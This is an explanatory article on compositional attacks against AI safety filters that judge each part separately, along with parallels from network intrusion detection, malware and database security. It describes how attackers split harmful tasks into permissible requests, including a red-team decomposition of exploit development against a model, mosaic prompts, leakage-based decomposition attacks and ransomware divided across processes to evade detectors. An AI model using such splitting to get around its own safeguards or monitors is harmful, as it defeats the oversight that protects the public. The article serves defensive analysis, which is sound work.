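# Compositional attacks on AI safety filters that judge each part separately

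## How safety filters divide up the work

A compositional attack on an AI safety filter spreads a harmful aim across several parts, each of which looks harmless to the program that inspects it. The parts may be a question and its answer, a picture and its caption, successive messages in one conversation, or requests that different accounts send on different days. Such attacks are possible because many developers split inspection among several programs, each covering only one kind of harm, one message, one medium or one side of the conversation.

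### The model's refusals and the detectors around it

Large language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, learn in training to refuse some requests. Anthropic, which develops Claude, tests this layer of defence by itself. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released that September, reports that without added instructions the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, each sent as a single message. The requests covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. With the standing instructions that Anthropic places ahead of conversations on claude.ai, the share rose to 99.53%. Anthropic graded strictly, and some of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but still gave procedural detail. However, a defence that fails once in twenty attempts, or even once in two hundred, gives little protection against somebody who can rephrase and try again.

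Developers therefore add detectors, programs separate from the model's own judgment that score an input, output or action for harm and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Some detectors are small, such as probes, which are simple classifiers that read the numerical activity inside the main model while it processes text. Others are themselves language models, such as guard models, which are trained to detect harm using a written list of categories. An attacker who persuades the main model to help still has to get past the detectors, and developers can retrain a detector without changing the main model.

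Suppose a user asks for help with a piece of code. An input detector scores the request. If the score is below the threshold, the request goes to the model, which answers or refuses. An output detector scores the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a design in which the output detector scores the text as the model writes it and can cut it off midway. If the model works as an agent, running commands and editing files, detectors may score those actions too. The developer decides what happens when a detector flags something. The system may block the item, escalate it to a slower, more accurate detector or a human reviewer, or hand the request to a weaker model.

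### Scores, thresholds and the union rule

A small invented example shows how developers measure a detector. A biology detector scores nine requests between 0 and 1. The four harmful requests get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The five harmless ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four harmful requests, so its recall, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless requests, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags, is 20%. Moving the threshold trades one figure against the other:

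| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 40% |

Both figures depend on the threshold, so researchers often also report the AUC, which does not. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, and random guessing gives 0.5. In the example, the harmful request scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, so the AUC is 0.85.

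Even a modest false-positive rate can make a filter impractical, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared the labels that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to conversations with those of human experts, and found a recall of 90.36% and a false-positive rate of 9.34%. These figures are quite respectable for a reference in labelling data, which is how the team used GPT-4o, but a live filter with the same rates would perform badly. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a million requests would yield about 900 correct flags and more than 93,000 false ones.

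Most systems have more than one detector and need a way to combine their verdicts. The simplest is the union rule, which blocks a request if any detector flags it. Adding a detector to a union can raise both recall and the false-positive rate, and can lower neither. If ten detectors each flag 1% of harmless requests, the union will flag between 1%, if they all flag the same requests, and 10%, if no two flag the same request. If their errors are independent, the figure is about 9.6%. A developer who keeps adding detectors must therefore raise the thresholds for flagging or frustrate more users by blocking harmless requests.

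The union rule also doesn't add scores across detectors. If the filter in the example had a cybersecurity detector as well as the biology detector, both with a threshold of 0.5, a request that scored 0.4 on each would pass, just like a request that scored 0.4 on one and zero on the other.

### Where the lines fall, and why

The most familiar way to divide the work is by harm category. A harm taxonomy lists these categories and defines each one, and taxonomies differ a good deal between companies. The one that Nandwana and colleagues use at the game platform Roblox has 25 categories. Besides terrorism and child exploitation, it includes soliciting donations, paid random items and directing users off the platform, which matter to a game company with many young users. Aegis 2.0, a public dataset for training and testing guard models, has 12 core categories and 9 finer ones. Even when products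 use the same label, their rules may differ. For example, talk of dating may be fine in a product for adults but unacceptable in one for children.

Some detectors look for a type of attack instead of a harmful subject. When Claude Fable 5 returned to general use at the start of July 2026, it had a new classifier for one particular jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards). That jailbreak had prompted US export controls. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new technique.

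Safety filters also divide work by modality, the medium of the content. A detector that reads only text cannot score a photograph, so a product that accepts both needs either a second detector or one that handles both media. Filters may also use separate detectors for the user's input and the model's output. A stateless detector divides the work further by judging each message alone, while a stateful one also uses what it has kept from earlier messages. Stateless detection is simpler to run because the developer doesn't have to store anything about the user or decide how long an old suspicion should count.

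Specialised detectors, each responsible for a single category, attack type, modality or side of the exchange, have practical advantages. Different staff can own different policies and revise one without disturbing the rest. Each detector can have its own training data and its own threshold, which matters when missing a weapons request is far more harmful than missing an insult. The amount of data also varies widely between categories. The test set that Nandwana and colleagues built has 124 examples of illegal and regulated goods but only two of paid random items and one of intellectual property violations, too few to estimate recall for the rare categories. A detector that is cheap to run can screen everything and leave a more expensive one to read what remains. When a named detector flags something, an auditor also knows which policy it applied.

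A developer can have many of these benefits without having many detectors. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe a guard model that reads a text once and scores it for overall safety, 14 harm categories and 11 types of attack. It has 0.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, against 7 to 27 billion for the guard models in their comparison, and it processes up to 16 times as much text in the same time. The category labels serve to route cases to the right policy and to keep audit logs. On harmful prompts it reached an average F1 of 87.7, against 89.4 for the best competitor. (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.)

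GLiGuard bases every label, including a general verdict of safe or unsafe, on a single reading of the whole text, so it could learn that two mild signals are dangerous together. Separate detectors that exchange only their final verdicts can't combine mild signals in this way. But GLiGuard's decision rule still resembles a union, because each category has a fixed threshold of 0.5 and a single harmful label is enough to override a general verdict of safe. For their main results, Zaratiana and colleagues left the attack-type labels out of the rule because the general verdict and the harm categories alone gave the best average F1. GLiGuard also can't combine the text with images, which it doesn't accept, or with an earlier conversation unless someone includes it in the input.

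### The safeguards on Claude Fable

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, divides its safeguards by domain. It came out together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, which only vetted partners could use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists new classifiers for four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work that would accelerate frontier AI development, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's outputs. These supplement older classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

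These classifiers run on every request. When one fires in the consumer apps, the system by default sends the request to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology and chemistry requests go to Claude Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API get a refusal with a category, unless they have set up a fallback. A flag in any one domain is enough, so the classifiers together act like a union rule. Anthropic's descriptions don't include the thresholds or any way that suspicion in one domain affects another.

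The cybersecurity detector for Fable 5.1 works in two stages. A probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads the escalated traffic, and its judgment and the probe's verdict together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agentic tasks, which it regards as the route to widespread abuse. In the company's own coverage test, the system's recall reached the ceiling, but it blocked more defensive coding work than the safeguards on Opus 5 did.

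A written policy defines where the cybersecurity domain ends. Anthropic sorts uses into four tiers: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. ("Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.) The Fable 5 classifier is meant to block the prohibited and high-risk tiers. It also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, including a large fraction of the low-risk tier. Penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's systems with permission, is in the high-risk tier. It differs from crime in who does the work and under what authority, which can seldom be determined from the wording of a request. The classifier does not cover fraud without malware or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some activities outside its scope, and Anthropic does not count others as harmful.

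Biology has its own set of filtering rules. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of rules that separates permitted from restricted content, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. That figure doesn't measure recall, and Anthropic says only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. The current generation still separates safeguards by domain. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the Fable version.

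These classifiers divide harm by domain, but each looks across a conversation rather than at one message at a time. Anthropic explains that the checks on Fable 5 and 5.1 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. This makes each classifier a joint detector, which reads several parts together before classifying them.

### Splitting the harm

Trajectory Labs, a contracted red-teaming firm (one that attacks systems to find their weaknesses), spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known software flaws. Requests that stated the objective triggered Fable's safeguards. In ten sessions, the testers instead split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational and allowed by Anthropic's policy, without showing Fable the target or the overall aim. Six sessions produced no working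 exploit. The other four did, but only with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, which would make the practical gain to an attacker small, but it did not report a test of this with the result.

The Trajectory Labs sessions used a decomposition attack, a compositional attack that splits a harmful task into subtasks sent as separate requests. More familiar jailbreaks only disguise a request, for instance by presenting it as fiction or role-play, or by writing it in a code. Everything harmful is still in the one item that the detector reads, so a better detector would recognise it. Better detection of any single request would not have helped in the Trajectory Labs sessions, because each request was permissible.

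A reconstruction attack is a borderline case. It scatters the pieces of a harmful request through one larger prompt for the model to reassemble, so an input detector receives all of them. Whether the detector flags them depends on whether it combines them as the model does.

The lines along which developers divide detection are also the lines along which an attacker can divide the harm:

| Split | The parts | What a divided defence may lack |
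|---|---|---|
| Across categories | Elements of one request that belong to different harm categories | A detector that weighs the categories together |
| Within one exchange | Fragments of one prompt, or a prompt and its answer | For the output detector, the prompt; for the input detector, the answer |
| Across modalities | Text and an image | A detector that takes in both media |
| Across turns | Successive messages in one conversation | The earlier messages |
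| Across sessions and accounts | Requests in separate conversations, from separate users or to separate models | Any record that connects them |

An attack can span several of these divisions at once. In one of the four successful sessions, the testers had Fable write components in fresh conversations and had the other model write the component that aimed the attack at its target.

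## Why harmless parts can make a harmful whole

Each of these splits leaves a detector with only part of the evidence. A case with two parts is enough to work out how much this weakens detection and why better training can't make up for it.

### Two parts, four combinations

Suppose a user can give an AI agent two add-ons, one that reads private files and one that sends data over the internet. Reading the files is harmless if nothing leaves the computer, and sending data is harmless if none of it is private. The agent can leak the files only if it has both add-ons.

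| A reads private files | B sends data out | Outcome | Best score from A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Harmless | Low |
| No | Yes | Harmless | Low |
| Yes | No | Harmless | High |
| Yes | Yes | Harmful | High |

A detector that reads only A must score the last two rows equally, because A is the same in both. At best, it scores both above the first two. With the tie counted as half a win, its AUC over the three pairs is at most (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 5/6, about 0.83. If a reviewer looks only at the top-ranked case and ties are broken at random, the reviewer sees the harmful case at most half the time. A detector that reads only B has the same limits. A larger model or more training data would not raise them, because the input lacks the information that separates the two rows.

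The figure of 5/6 assumes that the three harmless combinations are equally common, which is seldom true of real traffic. If a share w of the harmless cases has the same A as the harmful one, the best possible AUC is 1 − w/2, which is 5/6 when w is 1/3. If nine in ten harmless agents also read private files, the best possible AUC is 0.55, barely better than guessing. An attacker who knows or probes the defence and adapts to it would therefore choose parts that most harmless users also need.

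Giving each part its own detector and applying the union rule doesn't help. To catch the harmful pair, at least one detector must flag its part, which also flags the harmless combination containing that part. If only one detector flags its part, recall is 100% and the false-positive rate is one in three. If both do, the false-positive rate rises to two in three. A joint detector can score the harmful pair above all three harmless combinations, giving an AUC of 1.

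### Combining verdicts and combining evidence

A developer can get some of this benefit without a joint detector by changing what the separate detectors output. Suppose each detector scores a part 0 if it is innocuous, 0.4 if it is mildly suspicious, and 0.9 if it is harmful by itself. The developer wants to block any item with a harmful part or two mildly suspicious parts, but let a single mildly suspicious part through.

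Suppose two detectors each score one part of a request, giving 0 to an innocuous part, 0.4 to a mildly suspicious one and 0.9 to a harmful one. The system should block two mildly suspicious parts, and a harmful part paired with an innocuous one, but pass a mildly suspicious part paired with an innocuous one. No rule for combining the detectors' answers can do this if each detector reports only whether its score is above its own threshold. If both thresholds are 0.4 or higher, two mildly suspicious parts produce the same answers as two innocuous ones. If either threshold is below 0.4, that detector gives the same answer for a mildly suspicious part as for a harmful one. Adding the scores before applying a threshold solves the problem. With a threshold of 0.5 on the total, the system blocks the first two pairs, which total 0.8 and 0.9, and passes the third, which totals 0.4.

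Separate detectors can catch some conjunctions, which are harms that need two things at once, if the developer adds their scores instead of combining only their verdicts. But addition has drawbacks. The total grows with the number of parts, so twenty requests that score 0.05 each would reach 1. Adding scores also can't separate some harmful combinations from harmless ones. For example, a question may ask about a child's or an adult's medicine, and the answer may give a child's or an adult's dose. Only the two mismatches are harmful. Each question and each answer appears in one harmful case and one harmless case, so a detector that reads only one side has an AUC of 0.5. Adding the question and answer scores doesn't help. The two harmful totals together include each of the four part scores once, as do the two harmless totals, so both pairs have the same sum and the harmful totals can't both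 be higher than the harmless ones. The system has to consider which answer goes with which question, and the direct way to do that is to use an exchange classifier, which reads the two together.

### The non-compositionality theorem

The argument so far concerns what a detector can distinguish. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a related result about what AI agents can do, which is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. In the paper, a system is a set of capabilities, such as searching a database or making a booking, together with rules by which some capabilities produce others. The set's closure is everything the system can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden capabilities.

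The proof needs only one rule and three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't use the rule, so it never reaches f and is safe. But if an agent with u₁ works with an agent with u₂, they have both capabilities and reach f. In the add-ons example, u₁ is reading private files, u₂ is sending data out and f is leaking the files.

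Two agents that are each safe alone can reach a forbidden capability f together only if some rule needs at least two capabilities as inputs. If every rule needed only one, we could trace f back, one rule at a time, to a single starting capability. One of the agents must have had that capability, so it could have reached f alone and was already unsafe. A diagram that only shows how single capabilities lead to other ones therefore can't represent this failure.

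Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is old. Security researchers have studied for decades how a program can gain powers by combining permissions. The theorem states only that bad combinations exist, but later work gives a minimum number of them. *Safety as Computation* (2026) finds that a rule that produces something forbidden from k inputs creates at least 2^(k−1) − 1 unsafe pairs, which is the number of ways to divide the inputs between two agents so that each has at least one. A rule with two inputs allows one division and a rule with ten allows 511, so a defender who blocks one division may leave hundreds of others open.

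A developer who checks add-ons individually can get a formal guarantee of safety by banning all those that read private files, since the dangerous rule can then never apply, but this also rules out every harmless use of those add-ons. Spera concludes that a system has no such guarantee if its developers check components only individually, however carefully they design the components. That conclusion is too strong if it covers every possible check.

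*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a short proof that approving agents individually can force a regulator to either allow a dangerous pair or exclude a safe one. Suppose agent A₁ is dangerous with B₁ and A₂ is dangerous with B₂, but A₁ is safe with B₂ and A₂ is safe with B₁. To allow both safe pairs, the regulator must approve all four agents. The list of approved agents then also allows the two dangerous pairs.

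Checking a whole system is much easier if somebody has written down its capabilities and rules. A computer can then find the closure in time roughly proportional to the size of the rule set. Spera also suggests listing the minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if any one member is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities contain one of these sets. Compiling the list can be very slow, but a developer would do it in advance and could then check each new group quickly. Neither method accounts for dangerous rules that nobody has thought to write down.

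### The same theorem in Datalog

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) translates the theorem into Datalog, a simple language for drawing conclusions from databases. Each capability becomes a fact and each rule becomes an if-then statement. If a program's only rule is "if p₁ and p₂, then q", a database containing only p₁ or only p₂ does not yield q, but merging the two databases does. When q stands for "the system reaches something forbidden", this is the same theorem.

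Spera proves that the translation is exact in both directions for the simplest kind of Datalog, in which facts have no variables. The translation lets developers use database methods to update a safety check when a tool changes, without repeating the whole calculation. It also makes it easy to see that, in this model, adding something to an unsafe set can never make it safe, because adding a fact in this kind of Datalog never cancels a conclusion. The model therefore can't represent a real permission such as a client's written consent, which turns the same intrusion from a crime into a penetration test.

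### Agent skills that pass inspection one at a time

Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks of tool-using agents to find out how often rules with several inputs occur in practice. In 42.6% of the tasks, at least one step needed several earlier results at once. These are mostly ordinary dependencies, like an itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel booking, so the structure behind the theorem is common, but the figure doesn't measure how often it causes harm. Most of the labelling for one benchmark was automatic, and a planned replication on two others was still pending.

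Agent skills offer more direct evidence. A skill is a bundle of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do, and users can download skills from public registries. Security scanners mostly examine skills one at a time, although an agent may load several in the same session. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 1,520 skills from a registry called ClawHub. They used text patterns to label each skill with up to eight capabilities, and listed ten forbidden combinations, including file reading with outbound network access. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and 47,075 of those pairs (22.25%) had a forbidden combination when the two skills' capabilities were pooled.

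Most of these flags were wrong, often because the text patterns matched a passing mention in a skill's documentation, even one explaining that the skill needed no access key. To correct for this, a human auditor judged 200 sampled cases, each a pair and one forbidden combination that it matched. After weighting, 18.2% were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). From this, Wang and colleagues project that about 4% of all pairs are risky, assuming that a pair's matches are either all valid or all invalid. The estimate depends on a single auditor, who saw the opinions of two language models before judging. Even so, 4% would be more than 8,000 pairs in one registry, and a scanner that applied the same rules to one skill at a time would miss them all.

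A risky pair does not by itself make an agent misbehave. Wang and colleagues asked agents outright to download and run an unknown program, after giving them pairs of skills that together allowed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the full set of commands in all nine trials, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight of nine, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. In a separate test on six models from other companies, they kept the request fixed and changed the skills:

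| Skills supplied | Models complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 trials |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The risky pair did not raise compliance. However, the request was openly suspicious and the models had no tools to run, so this test is weak evidence about attacks in which each step looks innocent. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of harmless skills in a sandbox. They report that some unmodified pairs produced malicious behaviour, while others did not, even though they had all the necessary capabilities between them.

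Skills can also interact badly without pooling their capabilities. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) distinguishes capability flow, in which one skill's output feeds another skill's actions, from trust transfer and authorization confusion. In trust transfer, a later step trusts an earlier skill's output more than it should, and in authorization confusion, it treats that output as giving more permission than it should. A list of each skill's capabilities would not reveal either of these last two problems.

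Wang and colleagues propose a simple joint detector that runs whenever a user installs a skill. It combines the capabilities of all installed skills, blocks the most serious forbidden combinations and warns about the others. The check takes less than a millisecond, but it can find only the ten combinations on its list. It also relies on the same text patterns that produced many false flags in the study, so a registry that adopted it unchanged would annoy many users with false alarms for each real risk it caught.

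### Mosaic prompts

The same reasoning applies to a language model's output. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe an attack they call mosaic prompts. A user requests harmless pieces in separate conversations and then assembles them according to a plan. The components of a malicious program, for example, may each have ordinary uses. The filter judges each piece correctly but has no access to the other pieces or the plan. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov found a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, which allows several robots to poison someone together by each performing an innocent act.

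Formally, a forbidden text can be written as a structure S applied to permissible expressions e₁ to eₙ. This is always possible if the pieces are small enough, because a filter that blocked individual letters would make the model useless. In the most extreme case, a filter allows only two different answers. Each answer can still carry one bit if the model follows encoding instructions perfectly and the input filter lets those instructions through, so a user could in principle recover any forbidden text over many conversations.

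The example of letters also shows why this is less alarming than it sounds. Somebody who can arrange letters into a forbidden text already knows the text, so the model has contributed nothing. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker must know how the pieces fit together and which permissible requests will yield them, though they add that a model may sometimes explain how to assemble the pieces too. The attack is most useful when the pieces are hard to make and easy to assemble, and a guarantee that a harmful output can be split into permissible pieces does not establish how often they are like this.

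Glukhov and colleagues prove a separate, stricter result about filters that read only the model's output. An encrypted harmful answer can look like any other string, so a filter without the key can't identify which strings are safe. This impossibility proof excludes "global" filters, which also read the user's input. An exchange classifier is a global filter and might detect the instructions to encrypt, but it would still be exposed to mosaic prompts because the pieces are in different conversations.

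### Leaks that add up

In a mosaic attack the pieces are components of the forbidden text, but an attacker may also be able to work out a forbidden answer from clues. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to make the model produce a particular forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary tries to learn something, and succeeds to the extent that the model's answers make the attacker more confident of the truth, even if no single answer is forbidden.

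One measure of the leakage of impermissible information is p₁ × log(p₁/p₀), where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before and after the exchange. Using natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage of about 1.98, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 gives about 0.02. The probability grows ninefold in both cases, but multiplying by p₁ makes the second result much smaller because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

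Researchers tested this idea with decomposition attacks, in which a small attacking model split a question into sub-questions and sent them separately to a larger, guarded model. They used 744 multiple-choice questions from a dataset that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. At least one of two guard models flagged each question when it appeared on its own. The attacking model could make up to six exchanges with the larger model before answering the original question. On average, decomposition extracted more information than PAIR, a jailbreak method in which a model repeatedly rewrites its prompt, and it triggered the filters less often.

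The attack often failed when a sub-question left out necessary context, or when the original question asked for a single fact that couldn't be usefully split into parts. Multiple choice also makes the attack easier, because the correct answer is always among the options. Choosing that answer is much easier than carrying out a harmful project, and benchmarks that decompose whole tasks come closer to measuring the ability to do the latter.

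Defending against an inferential adversary means limiting how much the answers leak in total. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a defence limits the expected leakage of each answer to ε, k answers can leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. In simple cases this extra term is zero, so ten answers leak at most 10ε. It matters when answers reveal more together than separately. For example, two strings of digits may each look random and reveal nothing, but subtracting one from the other gives a secret number. The limit also assumes a fixed k, which an attacker can increase by opening more accounts.

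The defence makes the model less useful to harmless users. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a mechanism that returns the model's real answer with some probability and otherwise returns a safe response, such as an empty one. If the worst possible answer would leak 1 unit and the developer allows 0.1, the mechanism can give the real answer only one time in ten. If safe responses are useless to harmless users, they lose 90% of the model's value wherever the mechanism operates. The developer would have to reduce this to one time in a hundred to keep the total leak from ten answers to 0.1, even in the simple case without dependence.

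Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a harmless user can learn from any system that keeps leakage below ε. The limit is low when what the user wants to know largely overlaps with forbidden knowledge, and it can be high when the two have little to do with each other. A filter can therefore be strict about nerve agents without making the model worse at French grammar, but it will probably make the model worse at toxicology. How much worse is hard to say, because the mechanism's settings depend on the worst leakage over all questions and all attackers' prior beliefs, and the paper defines this quantity but does not estimate it for any real model.

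### Costs, and what a joint detector needs

An attack that is always possible may still be too slow or expensive to be worth attempting. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) relates the number of queries an attacker needs to how much each reply discloses. In its experiments on seven language models, attacks took about a thousand queries when the model showed only its answer, about a hundred when it also showed the numerical scores behind its choice of words, and a few dozen when it showed its full reasoning. The attacks were jailbreaks, extraction of hidden instructions and recovery of deleted knowledge, so the numbers don't carry over to decomposition attacks. However, the results suggest that developers can increase the number of queries an attack needs by disclosing less in each reply.

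Joint detectors, which read both parts together, are the more obvious remedy, but the theorems don't guarantee that one will work. The limit of 5/6 applies to the best possible detector of a single part, and the theorems set no corresponding minimum for a real detector that reads both. A joint detector has to recognise that the combination is dangerous, either from a list like that of Wang and colleagues or from training. Detectors face the same difficulty with image-text pairs that are harmful only together.

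A filter can judge the whole only if it receives all the parts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* observes that a monitor with access to every agent's context would reduce part of the multi-agent problem to the single-agent problem. But the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety mechanisms. A company would then need its competitors' or customers' records to check the whole.

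Even a complete record of one model's traffic may not show the harm. In the successful Trajectory Labs sessions, a detector that analyzed every request to Claude Fable together would have found only permissible coding tasks. The rest of the attack was in the second model's traffic and the testers' plan.

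## Split attacks and reassembly in computer security

Security engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Their monitors inspected one packet, one program or one database query at a time, and attackers spread the harm over several. The usual remedy was to put the pieces back together before judging them. This worked better in some fields than in others.

### Fragmented network traffic

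Computers send data over a network in packets, and a packet that is too large for part of the route may be split into smaller fragments. The receiving computer reassembles the data in order. A network intrusion detection system monitors this traffic for signs of attack, such as a string of characters that exploits a known flaw. If it searches each packet separately, it will miss a string that starts in one packet and ends in the next.

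The monitor therefore has to reassemble the traffic too. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that a monitor that only listens can't do this reliably, because it may not end up with the same message as the receiver. A blog post, *IDS Evasion Part I* (2011), defines two ways this happens. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the receiver rejects, and an evasion attack is the reverse. For example, an insertion attack on a monitor that searches for the word "steal" might add a damaged packet containing an X in the middle of the word. A receiver that checks packets for damage discards the X and reads "steal", but a monitor that skips this check reads "steXal" and misses the word.

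*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* identifies two problems. The traffic alone doesn't contain enough information to determine what is happening on the receiving computer, and because the monitor only listens, traffic keeps flowing uninspected if the monitor breaks down. Reassembly also takes memory because the monitor must store the unfinished messages of every connection it watches, and an attacker can take up more of that memory by starting many messages without finishing them. If the monitor discards old fragments sooner than the receiver does, the two will again reassemble the message differently.

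An engineer can remove much of the disagreement by placing the monitor in the path of the traffic and having it forward only the version it has reassembled and inspected. This slows the traffic, and the connection may be cut if the monitor fails. The monitor still can't read encrypted messages without the keys.

### Malware and apps that divide the work

Antivirus software often inspects processes (running programs). Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, has to list folders and read, write and rename very many files. Few harmless programs do this, so a detector can recognise ransomware by its behaviour even if the code is new.

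De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2019), in *The Naked Sun*, evaded such detectors by dividing the work of ransomware among cooperating processes. One of their targets was ShieldFS, an academic detector that they rebuilt from its published description. They first simulated the division using recorded activity from 42 ransomware samples:

| Division of the work | Processes | Accuracy of ShieldFS |
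|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98.6% |
| Equal shares | 2 | 65.5% |
| Equal shares | 10 | 20.1% |
| Equal shares | About 11,000 | 0% |
| One type of operation per process | 20 | 0% |
| Each process imitates a typical harmless program | 170 | 0% |

A working prototype with 18 processes then ran in a virtual machine without triggering a single flag.

Dividing the work by type of operation took far fewer processes than dividing it equally. All the ransomware samples listed folders and read, wrote and renamed files, while only about 19% of the harmless programs did all four. ShieldFS had learned to rely on this combination, so a process that did only one of the four looked harmless even when it did so often. An attacker who knows which signals a detector combines can start by separating them.

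ShieldFS already had a joint detector, which scored the activity of all processes together, but it ran only when the verdict on a single process was uncertain. Each part of the divided ransomware looked clearly harmless, so the joint detector never ran. Another detector, RWGuard, failed in the same way because its additional checks started only after its behaviour detector had flagged a process. The same weakness can affect language-model safeguards that use a low-compute detector to select what a better one checks.

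De Gaspari and colleagues suggest that a defender could group new processes that behave alike and score each group as one program. This might catch an attack that uses 11,000 processes, but one that uses 18 is much less conspicuous. Tracing which processes communicate would also help to group them, but this is hard without slowing the computer, and processes can communicate covertly.

Phone apps can collude like the two add-ons in the earlier example, because the operating system grants permissions to each app separately. An app that can read the user's contacts may pass them to one that can use the internet. A joint check would pool the permissions of apps that can communicate and look for dangerous combinations, as Wang and colleagues did with agent skills.

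A phone with 80 apps has 3,160 pairs to check, while a store with a million apps has about 500 billion. Checking on the phone therefore takes far less work, but it happens after the store has distributed the apps. Pooled permissions show only what two apps could do together. To find out what they actually do, a reviewer has to trace data between them, and apps have many good reasons to exchange data, such as sharing a photo.

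### Inference from permitted database queries

A statistical database gives totals and averages but keeps individual records confidential. The simplest protection inspects each query and refuses to answer if it covers too few people. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* notes that the rule also needs an upper limit. Without one, a user could ask for the total over everybody, then the total over everybody except one person, and subtract to find that person's value.

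Suppose a company has 100 employees, and its database answers only queries that cover between 5 and 95 of them. One of the company's 20 engineers is a woman. A user asks for the total salary of all engineers, $1,630,000, and then for the total salary of male engineers, $1,540,000. Both queries are within the limits, but subtracting the second answer from the first shows that the woman earns $90,000.

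Here "male engineers" is a tracker, a query condition that helps isolate someone the database won't report on directly. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows that trackers can almost always defeat the rule against small groups. *Secure Databases* (1979) concludes that access controls that keep no record of the information already given out are the wrong tools for this problem.

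Adam and Wortmann's (1989) survey of database protections lists auditing as one way to restrict queries. An auditor logs each user's answered queries and refuses a new one if its answer, combined with the earlier ones, would reveal a confidential value. When the answers are salary totals, for example, each one is an equation, so the auditor can calculate whether the equations together determine anyone's salary. The auditor is a joint detector with an exact definition of harm. But the log keeps growing, and each answer restricts what the database can safely answer later. Because each user has a separate log, two users can also evade the auditor by asking one query each and combining the answers. A single log for all users prevents this, but then one user's queries may cause the database to refuse another's.

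Refusals can reveal information. Suppose a user knows that the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Cal is $90,000, and asks for the highest salary among Ana and Ben. If the answer is also $90,000, the auditor can give it, since it doesn't reveal who earns that amount. If the answer is lower, Cal must earn $90,000, so the auditor refuses. A user who knows how the auditor works can then infer Cal's salary from the refusal.

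A database can instead give approximate answers. Dorothy Denning proposed calculating each statistic from a random sample of the matching records, so that the user can't control exactly whose data it includes. The relative error is smaller for larger groups, which suits researchers who study them. *Optimal Disclosure Limitation Strategy in Statistical Databases* derives conditions under which combining noise with refusals protects better against trackers than either does alone. Approximation is less useful for a language model, because a program with random errors may not run.

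### Stateful detection of attacks on image classifiers

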